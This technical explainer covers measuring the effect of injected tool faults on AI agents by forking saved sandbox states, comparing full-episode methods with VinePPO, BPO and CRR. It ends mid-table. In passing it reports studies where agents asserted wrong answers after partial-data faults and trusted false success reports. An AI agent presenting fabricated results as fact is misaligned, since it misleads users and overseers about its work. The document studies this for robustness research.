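# Estimating the effect of a fault on an AI agent by branching from a saved state

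## What is a fault effect, and why is it expensive to measure with full episodes?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It reads the task, runs a shell command or queries a database, reads the result, and continues until it submits its work or runs out of steps. Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can change files and records without affecting anything outside. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a fairly typical sandbox, with eight tools that operate on a real file system, a SQLite database, a local web server and a restricted shell.

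Tools fail in ordinary use when services time out, field names change or caches return stale values. Researchers imitate these failures by injecting faults, which are deliberate changes to a tool result or to the environment, such as an error message, a timeout or a wrong answer.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task by a text description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier, a program that checks the end state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob. The starting database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the verifier checks for a confirmed booking in Bob's name on the cheaper one. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, a step is one tool call and its result, and the policy is the language model with its current weights and sampling settings.

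Now suppose a fault changes the cheaper fare to 600 in the search result but not in the database. An agent that trusts the result books the wrong flight and scores 0, while an agent that queries the fare again may still score 1. Because the policy samples its output at random, the same agent can do either on different attempts. The fault's harm is therefore a change in the agent's probability of success, and a single pair of runs gives almost no information about it.

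### Why trainers want to know which faults hurt

Faults in general clearly lower agents' pass rates. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and fault-injected pass rates for seven models on ten sets of tasks. Faults lowered the rate in 69 of the 70 pairings, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The conditions were harsh, since even calls to tools that weren't deliberately blocked had only a 60% chance of coming back clean. Training seems to recover some of the loss. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on episodes with injected failures, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy's weights towards behaviour that scored well. The model's pass rate under faults on unseen retail tasks rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, and its clean pass rate stayed at about 64%.

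Training on faults can slow learning, though. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned nearly as well as usual when a few tool calls failed at random, but a 10% error rate slowed its convergence and made training more erratic. A trainer with a limited budget would rather use it on the faults that hurt the policy's performance, and faults do appear to differ in how much harm they do. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected four kinds of fault into multi-step tasks and found that only one, removing a tool, clearly changed where the agents ended up.

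### Value and fault effect

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected final score when the current policy continues from that state. If the verifier returns 0 or 1, this is the probability of success. The state includes everything the rest of the episode depends on, including the files, the records, the conversation so far and the steps remaining. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates value by sampling new runs of the policy from a given point onward, called continuations, and taking the fraction that succeed.

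The fault effect is then a difference between two values:

effect(s, f) = V(s) − V(s after f)

Here s is the state just before the fault f. Runs without the fault are the clean arm of the experiment, and runs with it are the faulted arm. A positive effect means the fault does harm.

The effect depends on the policy as well as the fault, so it can change whenever training changes the weights. It also depends on the state. A timeout at the start of a task may do no harm because the agent has plenty of steps left to retry, but the same timeout near the step limit may make the task fail. The effect cannot exceed V(s), because a fault cannot cause a failure where the policy would have failed anyway.

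The definition counts damage to the environment as well as to what the agent believes. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected a fault that blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool still reports success. The missing update and the misleading message are both part of the fault's effect, because s comes before them.

A fault's effect on the end state is separate from whether the agent notices the fault. Kraishan's agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%, yet the wrong values barely altered the end states. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads may change its report to the user but not the environment's end state. A verifier that checks only the environment would miss that harm, so a fault effect computed from its scores would not include it.

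### The full-episode method

The usual way to estimate a fault effect is to run the task many times from the beginning without the fault, run it many times with the fault, and subtract one success rate from the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns the same comparison into a standard metric by dividing accuracy under faults by accuracy without them and capping the ratio at 1.

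For example, a task might last 50 steps, with a fault in the result of step 40. The policy succeeds in 70% of clean episodes and 40% of faulted ones, so the true effect is 0.30. For simplicity, we assume that every episode reaches step 40 in much the same state, so 0.70 and 0.40 are also the values of that state without and with the fault.

Each episode yields a single 0 or 1, which is a noisy measurement. A score that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the clean arm has variance 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and the faulted arm has 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. With n episodes in each arm, the variance of the difference between the two success rates is (0.21 + 0.24)/n, or 0.45/n. A standard error of 0.05 means a variance of 0.0025, and so

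n = 0.45 / 0.0025 = 180 episodes per arm.

Two arms of 180 episodes, at 50 steps per episode, take 18,000 steps. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.40 for the effect of one fault at one point in one task.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes, or 720 per arm (72,000 steps). Weak faults also require many episodes. If the fault lowered success only from 0.70 to 0.65, an experimenter would need about 700 episodes per arm for the effect to be two standard errors from zero.

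Published comparisons tend to be much smaller than that. Gupta ran 80 episodes for each of several fault types and reported pass rates of 98.75% under timeouts and 93.75% under rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. The gap is four episodes out of 80, about 1.7 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so it is at best weak evidence that rate limits lower the pass rate more than timeouts do. Gupta estimates that tight confidence intervals on rare failures may take more than 10,000 episodes.

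Even a few hundred runs per condition can be too few to determine whether a fault has an effect. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This disagreement between identical measurements is called a replica floor, and it is the baseline for judging any other difference. Under timeouts the agreement was 59.6%, well within run-to-run variation. But with about 380 trials on each side, and again treating trials as independent, the data cannot rule out a loss of about ten percentage points. The safer reading is that the study did not detect an effect of timeouts, which does not show that they are harmless.

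Besides being noisy, full episodes repeat the steps before the fault, called the prefix, in every sample of both arms. In the 50-step example, the fault arrives after step 40, and until then the two arms differ only by chance. Prefixes take up 14,400 of the 18,000 steps, leaving 3,600 for the part of the task where the fault could make a difference.

Replaying the prefixes has some value. Real episodes reach step 40 in different states, so the full-episode method averages the fault effect over the states that the policy tends to reach, and a trainer may well want that average. But this variety also adds noise. An agent that has already ruined its work by step 30 will fail with or without the fault, so its episode adds only variance to the comparison.

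### Episodes that never meet the fault

Finally, some full episodes are wasted because the agent chooses its own actions and may never call the tool to which the experimenter attached a fault. Two of Kraishan's four faults were attached to particular tools, and they fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Kraishan dropped every trial in which the planned fault never fired, which left 1,694 of 1,920 to analyse.

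He and colleagues had almost no such losses. The fault triggered in 1,189 of 1,191 faulted runs, meaning that it took effect and the agent received the faulty result. They injected a fault only after the same agent configuration had solved the clean version of the task, and they started every run from the same reset state. Because of this screening, the results describe only tasks the agent could already do.

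If a fraction q of episodes reach the fault, the sample size must be divided by q. At q = 0.71, the running example needs 254 episodes per arm instead of 180, or 25,400 steps in total. This assumes the experimenter can discard episodes that don't reach the fault from both arms, which requires logging when the fault would have fired in clean runs. Kraishan's clean arm kept all 384 trials, so the missing-tool result compares agents that called the tool with a broader group that may include agents that didn't.

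An experimenter who discards no episodes needs even more of them. The arms then differ only in the fraction q of episodes, so the measured difference shrinks to q times the effect. Dividing by q to recover the effect also magnifies the error, so the required number of episodes grows by a factor of about 1/q², to roughly 360 per arm at q = 0.71.

Random injection makes a fault's effect even harder to measure, because a drop in success then reflects both the harm per fault and the number of chances for a fault to occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws faults independently at each eligible tool step, so longer tasks are likelier to meet at least one. At a 10% rate per step, a task with 5 eligible steps meets a fault 41% of the time and a task with 20 steps 88% of the time.

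Dilution is severe in the metric of Rabanser and colleagues, who report a fault rate of 0.2 per call and find most of their models near the ceiling on fault robustness. In their published pseudocode, the injector retries a faulted call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would then see an error in roughly one episode out of five. The near-perfect scores may be due as much to this low exposure as to the models' skill at recovering from faults.

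*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of dilution. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common interface through which agents call external tools. The researchers injected faults at that interface, using a mix based on problems reported in public software repositories. They ran 25 tasks with two models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds, which gave 450 runs under faults, each paired with a fault-free run. Most of the faults were permanent, so once triggered they affected every later call.

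In 55 of the 450 faulted runs, no fault fired at all. Iannillo and colleagues call these "zero-dose" runs. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never went off. The outcome measure was a score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigned as judge, so the figures are not success rates, but the arithmetic of dilution is the same:

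| Faulted runs | Number | Mean score without faults | Mean score under faults | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 8.08 | 3.23 | 60% |
| At least one fault fired | 395 | 8.15 | 2.72 | 67% |
| No fault fired | 55 | 7.61 | 6.93 | 9% |

The 60% figure describes the result of switching on this mix of faults for these agents. The 67% figure is closer to the harm done by a fault that fires, which a trainer choosing among faults would want to know, but it is also imperfect because of the runs it excludes. The 26 runs with a dormant fault dropped out mostly by chance, through the injector's random draws. The 29 runs without a tool call dropped out because of what the agent did, and in 17 of them the judge rated the answer plausible though it rested on no tool evidence. As Iannillo and colleagues point out, the zero-dose runs are not a randomized control group. Since no fault fired in them,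 their 9% drop must come from chance and from the way the agents' own behaviour selected these runs.

Branching avoids much of this computation by running the steps before the fault once, saving the sandbox, and sampling several continuations from that state with the fault and several without it. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) already replaces independent full episodes with forks of a saved sandbox in reinforcement learning, but it branches on the agent's own actions, not on faults. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives another reason to fork before the fault, because an error may have changed the environment as well as what the agent reads.

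## How does sampling continuations from a saved state measure its value, and has it worked?

Branching depends on a good estimate of V(s) at the saved state, which is called the branch point. The estimate is the average final score of K continuations sampled from that state:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Here R_k is the final score of continuation k. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that an average over random samples approximates an expected value.

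Suppose the policy would succeed 70% of the time from step 40 of the earlier example. Ten continuations might produce five, seven, or nine successes, because the standard error of the average is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 10), or about 0.14. Any one estimate may be off, but the estimates are unbiased, meaning they don't tend to be too high or too low. This requires every continuation to start from the same state, follow the same policy with the same sampling settings, and be scored by the same verifier.

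Reinforcement learning more often estimates values with a value network, a second neural network that learns to predict the final score from the state. A prediction takes far less compute than K continuations, but it can be systematically wrong. Much of the evidence for sampling comes from comparisons with value networks.

### The vine method of 2015

Researchers developed mid-episode branching for simulated robots and video games. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to collect training data. The "single path" method runs ordinary episodes and credits each action with the rewards that followed it. The "vine" method also runs ordinary episodes, but then picks some of the states they passed through, tries several actions from each, and runs the policy for a short time after each action.

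Both methods estimate how good an action is. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected score if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action there:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Under the single path method, an action's credit depends partly on how promising the state already was. The vine method compares actions from the same state, so that influence cancels. Schulman and colleagues found that the vine method gives much better estimates of advantages than the single path method for the same number of samples. They also used the same random numbers for the noise in every branch, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

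The method needs many more simulator calls for each estimate, and it only works on a system that can be reset to an arbitrary state. Simulators usually allow this, but nobody can return a physical robot to the exact state it was in partway through a fall.

The 2015 results did not establish whether better estimates lead to better policies. Both methods solved the simulated locomotion tasks. On seven Atari games, the vine method scored far higher on Q\*bert (7,732.5 against 1,973.5) and Breakout (34.2 against 10.8), tied on Pong, and scored lower on the other four. Schulman and colleagues ran each method only once per game and warned that scores varied substantially from run to run.

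### VinePPO: returning to a state by re-feeding text

Language models made the reset requirement easy to meet, at least for tasks that consist only of text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems, where the state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. Returning to a state means giving the model that text again and letting it continue, with no files or records to restore.

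VinePPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a value network. It replaces the network's predictions with averages over K sampled continuations, nine by default. The advantage of a step is then

Â(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

where r_t is the reward for the step itself. The reward is zero until the final answer, so a step's advantage is the change it makes to the estimated probability of solving the problem.

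In one example, the task is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The correct first step is to find the x for which f(x) = 4, but the model proposed computing f(4), and the estimated probability of success fell by 0.6 at that step. The later steps had advantages of zero because the solution had already failed. A final score of 0 would have shown that the solution was wrong, but not which step caused the error.

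To save compute, Kazemnejad and colleagues calculated one advantage per reasoning step, roughly a line or a clause, and assigned it to every token in the step. They used the extra continuations only to estimate values, not to train the policy directly. VinePPO and their PPO baseline differed only in how they estimated values, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of the estimates.

#### How accurate were the values?

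Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the value estimates. At each reasoning step they sampled 256 continuations and treated the average result as the true value, with a standard error of at most √(0.25 / 256), or about 0.03. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems, the value network's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time throughout training.

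The network's errors were also systematic. It often gave high values to states from which the model almost always failed, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded. The sampled estimates had no such bias, and their errors were largest for values near 0.5.

The 70–90% hit rate must come largely from states where the model was nearly certain to succeed or to fail, so it doesn't show how accurate nine continuations are in general. The average of nine scores of 0 or 1 is a multiple of 1/9, so it can never fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Fault experiments may have fewer near-certain states, because a fault that does partial harm leaves a value in the middle, where sampling is least precise.

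A second test is closer to what a fault experiment needs. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from a shared state and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. VinePPO did so with high accuracy throughout training, while the value network stayed near chance (one in five) for most of it. The network had still passed a standard check, explaining 70–90% of the variance in values. A network can evidently track broad differences between easy and hopeless problems and still fail to rank states one step apart, which is the kind of difference a fault experiment has to measure.

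The network's error grew in later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. The sampled estimates instead became more accurate in later steps, because the model's behaviour grows more predictable as its context gets longer.

#### Did the better values pay for themselves?

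The better estimates led to better policies. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Every method used 64 training episodes per question. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a wider lead on the harder MATH problems, even though it used settings tuned for PPO.

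With the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations, K, increased from 1 to 3 to 9, though training worked even with K = 1. A single continuation gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, which is too crude to measure one state's value. It still works for training because the estimate is unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel over many updates.

Sampling made each training iteration slower. With the smaller model on MATH, an iteration averaged 380 seconds, against 80 for PPO. With the larger model, it averaged 583 seconds, against 312. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer iterations with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that, in total time, it reached that accuracy 3.0 times faster with the smaller model and 1.51 times faster with the larger one. The average iteration times are consistent with the larger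 model's figure, but they imply a speedup of about 1.9 times for the smaller model, so 3.0 is best treated as an upper estimate.

Some advantages that the method assigned were not meaningful. In another example, where the task was to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction, two routine, correct steps received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. Chance alone can produce advantages of this size, because with nine continuations at each of two states, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.24.

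### From text to sandboxes

Re-feeding the conversation to an agent in a sandbox restores what the agent has read and written, but not the files it has edited or the records it has changed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on working out which actions were responsible for an outcome (credit assignment). It distinguishes re-feeding text from resuming the model's exact internal state and from restoring the environment, and warns that re-feeding can add some noise.

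Zhang also gives the conditions under which comparing branches from a restored state measures a causal effect. Both branches must start from the same effective state, including the parts the agent cannot see, and must share the same later policy, step limit, verifier and treatment of randomness. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of one action relative to a stated alternative.

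If the hidden state isn't restored, it may be impossible to know even the sign of the effect. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that can be restated in terms of tools. Suppose a hidden setting in the environment is on half the time, and the agent's visible history is always the same. For reasons the log doesn't record, the agent uses tool A when the setting is on and tool B when it is off, and it always succeeds. Two explanations would produce identical logs. If A always works and B fails when the setting is on, A's average success rate is 0.5 higher. If B always works and A fails when the setting is off, B's is 0.5 higher. An experimenter could tell which is true by restoring the sandbox and trying the other tool.

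Two methods from 2026, Branching Policy Optimization (BPO) and Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), do restore the sandbox. Like VinePPO, they compare actions rather than faults, so all three provide evidence about measuring values from a saved state, but not about how much a fault harms an agent.

### BPO: scoring sibling actions against each other

The usual baseline for both sandbox methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of full episodes for each task. It credits every step of an episode with the number of standard deviations by which the episode's final score is above or below the group's average. A mistake in a successful episode therefore gets the same credit as the step that made up for it.

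*Branching Policy Optimization* replaces the group of separate episodes with a tree:

1. The policy runs one complete episode, the backbone.
2. The algorithm computes the entropy of the policy's choice at each step. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it strongly favours one.
3. It takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's state, at the steps with the highest entropy.
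4. From each snapshot it samples further actions and runs each one to the end of the task. The original action and the new ones form a set of K siblings.
5. Each sibling's advantage is its own final score minus the average score of the others.

For example, if four siblings score 1, 0, 0 and 1, each successful sibling gets 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about +0.67, and each failed one gets 0 − (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about −0.67. A sibling's own score is a one-sample estimate of Q(s, a), and the average of the others' scores is a Monte Carlo estimate of V(s), so the difference is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The paper also proves that this scoring method gives no more variance than scoring separate full episodes.

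BPO then passes some of this credit back to the steps before the branch point, shrinking it by 5% per step. This rule is harder to justify, because the advantage averages to zero by definition over the actions the policy might take at a branch point, so it carries no systematic information about whether an earlier step was good. The rule still seems to help training, since removing it lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points. A fault experiment needs only the comparison at the branch point, not this rule.

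The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model in three environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a text-based household; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues scored by hidden tests. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
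| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| BPO | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

The gaps are large compared with the spread between runs, which was about one to two points. But the comparison with VinePPO is weaker than the gaps suggest, because VinePPO had only eight value continuations per task in these experiments, while Kazemnejad and colleagues had used nine at every reasoning step. The result shows that BPO made better use of a small budget, but not how VinePPO would do in a sandbox at its original settings.

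#### What "matched compute" means here

*Branching Policy Optimization* matches compute between BPO and GRPO by the number of returns (final scores), not tokens. A continuation from step 20 of a 25-step task therefore counts as much as a full episode, though it takes only about a fifth of the steps. If the counts were equal, BPO generated fewer tokens than GRPO, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

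However, GRPO and BPO may not have used the same number of returns per task. GRPO used eight episodes per task. BPO with four branch points and four siblings at each produces 13 returns, which the researchers subsampled to match, and they also mention a smaller setting with seven. The headline WebShop figure of 67.8% also appears in a test with 13 returns per task. Extra returns probably explain little of the gain, because a version without branching scored only 62.4% with 13. Still, the success table doesn't show how much computation each method used.

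#### Does high entropy find the steps that matter?

On WebShop, a good part of the gain came from the choice of branch points. Branching at the highest-entropy steps gave 67.8%, compared with 64.5% for random steps and 60.8% for the lowest-entropy steps, which is below GRPO. When the policy is nearly certain what to do, the continuations sampled from the same state are nearly identical, so comparing them gives little information.

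Results on other tasks are more mixed. *APPO* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) resampled continuations from individual tokens in the output of tool-using agents. Tokens with higher entropy did not consistently lead to branches with more uncertain outcomes. Some entropy peaks seemed to reflect a rare choice of word rather than a real decision. *APPO* therefore combines entropy with a measure of how much the latest training update favours the text that followed.

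The conflict may be partly due to scale. BPO measures entropy once per step, at the first token of each action, while Wang and colleagues looked at every token, including those in the model's reasoning. Uncertainty between two commands is more likely to matter than uncertainty between two synonyms. This question matters less for a fault experiment, because the branch point is where the fault occurs.

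### CRR: scoring a real action against an alternative

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, also fork sandboxes during training, but use the forks differently. CRR starts with a group of ordinary episodes, as GRPO does. In each one it picks up to four steps, preferring those where the policy was uncertain and where the action changed something, such as a file edit. It restores the sandbox to the moment before the step, samples a different action, and lets the policy continue to the end. The advantage of the real action is then

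Â = R(real episode) − R(alternative episode)

With scores of 0 or 1, this is +1, 0 or −1. Steps that CRR does not pick keep an ordinary group-based credit. The alternative episode is used only for comparison, and the policy trains on the real one.

In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in parameter validation. It edited the right function but made a typo in an error message, and the hidden tests failed. A slightly different edit from the same state had the correct message and passed, so the original edit received −1. In another case, the agent read a test file at step 3 and went on to solve the task, while the alternative run read the documentation and failed, so reading the test file received +1.

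Li and colleagues caution that one pair of random continuations does not establish what an action caused. If both actions would lead to success half the time, the two scores will differ in half of all comparisons, and CRR will credit or blame an action that made no difference. This noise can average out in training because a full run collects up to 96,000 comparisons. But estimating the effect of one fault in one state requires sampling more continuations from that state.

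The size of the contrast also depends on the alternative. Suppose the policy takes action a 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those cases, but succeeds only 10% of the time after any other action. The value of the state is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, so the advantage of a is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. CRR excludes the real action when it samples the alternative, so its expected contrast is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Both numbers are correct, but the advantage compares a with the policy's average over all actions, including a, while CRR compares it only with the other actions. An estimate of this kind means little unless the researcher states the comparison.

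An alternative might also be so bad that it makes the real action look good. In a log of 20,000 forks, 12% of the alternatives were invalid actions. When Li and colleagues resampled these in a small test, the success rate rose only from 36.2% to 36.4%. The test used one training run, so it can rule out only a large dependence on invalid alternatives.

#### Results at equal time

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They ran CRR and GRPO on identical hardware for about 40 hours each, including all of CRR's forking. Averaged over three training runs, CRR solved 41.7% of the tasks and GRPO 36.7%. GRPO completed 37,824 training episodes and CRR 24,000, so forking helped more than the extra episodes did. GRPO probably would not have caught up with more time, because its success rate rose by only 0.2 points in the last quarter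 of the run.

This is a fairer test than BPO's, because elapsed time on the same machine includes the time spent generating tokens, handling snapshots and waiting. However, the test used only one model and one baseline, and Li and colleagues trained only on tasks whose tests gave the same result in three repeated runs. Results could be less favourable in sandboxes that behave less predictably.

#### Scoring actions or finding better solutions?

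CRR's gain could come mostly from the extra attempts at a task that forking gives the agent, rather than from measurement. Some of these attempts succeed where the original failed, and training on those successes would help even if the comparisons were useless as estimates.

Li and colleagues tested this with a control that they call Search-Select. It forks at steps chosen by the same rule, with the same four forks per episode and the same verifier. But it uses the forks only to look for a better result. If a branch scores strictly higher than the real episode, it replaces that episode in the training data, and ordinary GRPO does the rest. This happened for 12% of episodes. Each method had 48 GPU-hours per training run, a much smaller budget than in the main experiment, and the results are averages over three runs:

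| Method | Use of the forks | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 33.3 ± 0.7 |
| Search-Select | Replace the episode with a better branch | 34.4 ± 0.8 |
| CRR | Score the real action | 36.2 ± 0.6 |

Picking better branches gained 1.1 points over GRPO, and using the same kind of forks to score actions gained 2.9 points over GRPO. The 1.8-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although three runs per method is a small sample.

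The control does not show that CRR's individual scores are accurate. Search-Select discards every branch that fails to beat the original, while CRR also learns from the branches that do worse, and this alone may give it more to learn from. Only Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their estimates with a 256-sample reference, and they did so on mathematics text. Neither sandbox paper includes a comparable check.

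## How is a fault's effect estimated from the state just before it?

BPO and CRR change the agent's next action, whereas a fault experiment keeps the action and changes the result it returns. The same arithmetic applies to both, but the evidence for it comes from changing actions.

### The procedure

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much harm a timeout does when the agent searches for flights.

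1. Run the policy from the start of the task until it issues the chosen call, and hold the call before the tool executes it.
2. Take a snapshot. It covers the sandbox, the conversation up to and including the pending call, the number of steps left, and the injector, which is the program that intercepts tool calls and applies the fault.
3. Restore 2K copies of the snapshot.
4. In K copies (the clean arm), execute the call and return the true result. In the other K (the faulted arm), apply the fault.
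5. Let the policy continue in each copy until it submits or runs out of steps, with new random numbers for its sampling.
6. Score every continuation with the same verifier.
7. Subtract the faulted arm's average score from the clean arm's.

If C_k and F_k are the scores of the k-th clean and faulted continuations, the estimate is

estimated effect = (C₁ + … + C_K) / K − (F₁ + … + F_K) / K

With K = 10 continuations per arm, seven successes in the clean arm and four in the faulted arm give an estimated effect of 0.30. The standard error is about 0.21, so ten per arm give only a rough estimate.

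The experimenter saves the state after the agent has issued the tool call, so that every continuation in the faulted arm encounters the fault. The policy samples its actions, so if the experimenter saved the state one step earlier, some continuations would call a different tool and never encounter the fault. This would dilute the estimated effect, as happens with full episodes. However, the estimate applies only to states in which the agent makes this call.

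The snapshot also has to be taken before the tool runs. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a fork before the event measures the total effect. Editing only the conversation in a later state measures the effect of the text, with the environment unchanged. If the fault also damaged the environment, the repaired conversation would describe records that no longer exist.

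The clean arm of a fault experiment should consist of new continuations from the saved state, run without the fault. Using the original episode's outcome instead would save compute, but a single outcome is very noisy, and it is biased if the experimenter chose that episode because it succeeded. A restored agent may also behave differently from an uninterrupted one. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests whether changing one action would have rescued a failed run, addresses these problems with a placebo. It samples five continuations with the replacement action and five with the agent's original action, restores the state the same way for both, and takes the difference between their success rates.

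### How long does the fault last?

A fault is a rule for how the tool behaves from the chosen call onward, so an experimenter has to decide what happens when the agent retries. Kraishan's faults occur once, and later calls work normally. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. Missing files, refused permissions and malformed outputs are persistent, so retrying never helps. The agents answered correctly in 60.0% of runs with a timeout and 6.6% of runs with a refused permission. These two faults differ in more than persistence, but similar-looking first errors can lead to very different outcomes.

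The snapshot needs to include the fault injector's state, such as its count of past calls. Suppose the first two calls fail and later ones succeed. An injector that runs outside the sandbox and serves ten faulted copies at once would count all their calls together. The first two calls to arrive would fail, the other eight copies would receive the true result, and the estimated effect would be far too small. Each copy therefore needs its own counter, starting from the same value. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays language agents' decisions from restored states, includes counters and the states of random-number generators in its snapshots.

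Random numbers need care when retries succeed by chance. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that restored copies of a sandbox with random tool failures diverged from the original run until the saved state included the position of the random stream. Saving that position makes the copies agree, which is useful for checking a restore. But the same retry will then succeed in all ten copies or fail in all ten, so the result reflects one sequence of random outcomes, not the average harm of a fault that clears half the time. To measure the average, the experimenter can check the restore with the saved stream, then give each faulted copy its own stream.

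### Does the agent see an error?

A loud fault returns an explicit error, while a silent fault returns a plausible wrong result. The injector can often write an error message without running the tool, because the message doesn't depend on the true result. It usually has to build a silent fault from the true result. Kraishan's injector let the call succeed and then changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an element from a list or replaced a field.

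A fault sometimes leaves a tool's result unchanged. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a fault that returned partial data fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the true result had only one row. Counting those runs makes the fault look milder than it is. With a saved state, the experimenter can compare the altered result with the true one before running any continuations, and skip the branch point if they match.

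The rule also has to cover later reads, since an agent may check a suspicious value against another source. He et al. tested this with their blocked reservation update. When the stored reservation still contradicted the false report of success, the agent relied on the report in 47 of 56 cases. When they changed the stored record to match the report, the agent relied on it in all 56. An experimenter who doesn't specify what later reads return could get either result, depending on how the injector works.

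Loud and silent faults can also lead to different kinds of failure that a verifier doesn't distinguish. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, partial data led agents to assert a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, while a refused permission led them to report honestly that they had no result in 78.1%. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 gives both outcomes a 0. If the difference matters, the experimenter needs a second score for false claims, which can be computed from the same continuations.

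### Does the fault change the environment?

The same timeout message can follow a write that never happened or a write that went through. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a system that controls when an agent's tool calls become permanent, inject failures before a tool runs and failures after it has taken effect but before its result returns. Together with the faults of Kraishan and of He and colleagues, this gives four cases that the faulted arm has to handle differently:

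| Fault | Does the tool run? | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Failure before execution | No | An error or timeout |
| Lost acknowledgment | Yes | An error or timeout |
| Suppressed write | No, or its change is blocked | A report of success |
| Corrupted read | Yes | A plausible wrong value |

After a lost acknowledgment, the environment is the same in both arms. The harm comes later, if something sends the request again. In an example from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a payment service charges a customer for a renewal, the confirmation gets lost, and a retry charges the customer again. The simplest of the paper's setups for handling failed calls re-sends the call up to three times. In the five workflows without protection against repeated requests, this setup produced a duplicate in all 400 runs. It produced none in a database migration, because the database rejected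 the second attempt.

When the failure came before the write, Sah and colleagues saw no duplicates in the runs of capable agents, and the recovery methods performed about equally well. Retrying is the right response in that case. Whether an agent's usual retry after a timeout repairs or ruins the task therefore depends on the state of the environment, so the definition of the fault has to include that state as well as the error message. Branching makes both cases easy to measure, because two faulted arms can start from the same snapshot and share one clean arm.

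The verifier also has to detect the damage. A check that tests only for a confirmed renewal would give a score of 1 to an agent that charged the customer twice.

### Three quantities that people call the harm of a fault

The procedure estimates the effect at one state, V(s) − V(s after f). Full episodes estimate the average effect over the states in which the policy makes the call. To estimate that average by branching, an experimenter runs many prefixes, branches from each, and averages the differences. Many studies instead report the recovery rate, which is the success rate after the fault. This averages V(s after f) without comparing it to runs that have no fault.

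The following invented example shows how far apart they can be. A timeout hits the flight search in one of three kinds of state:

| State when the timeout occurs | Share of episodes | Value without the fault | Value with the fault | Effect |
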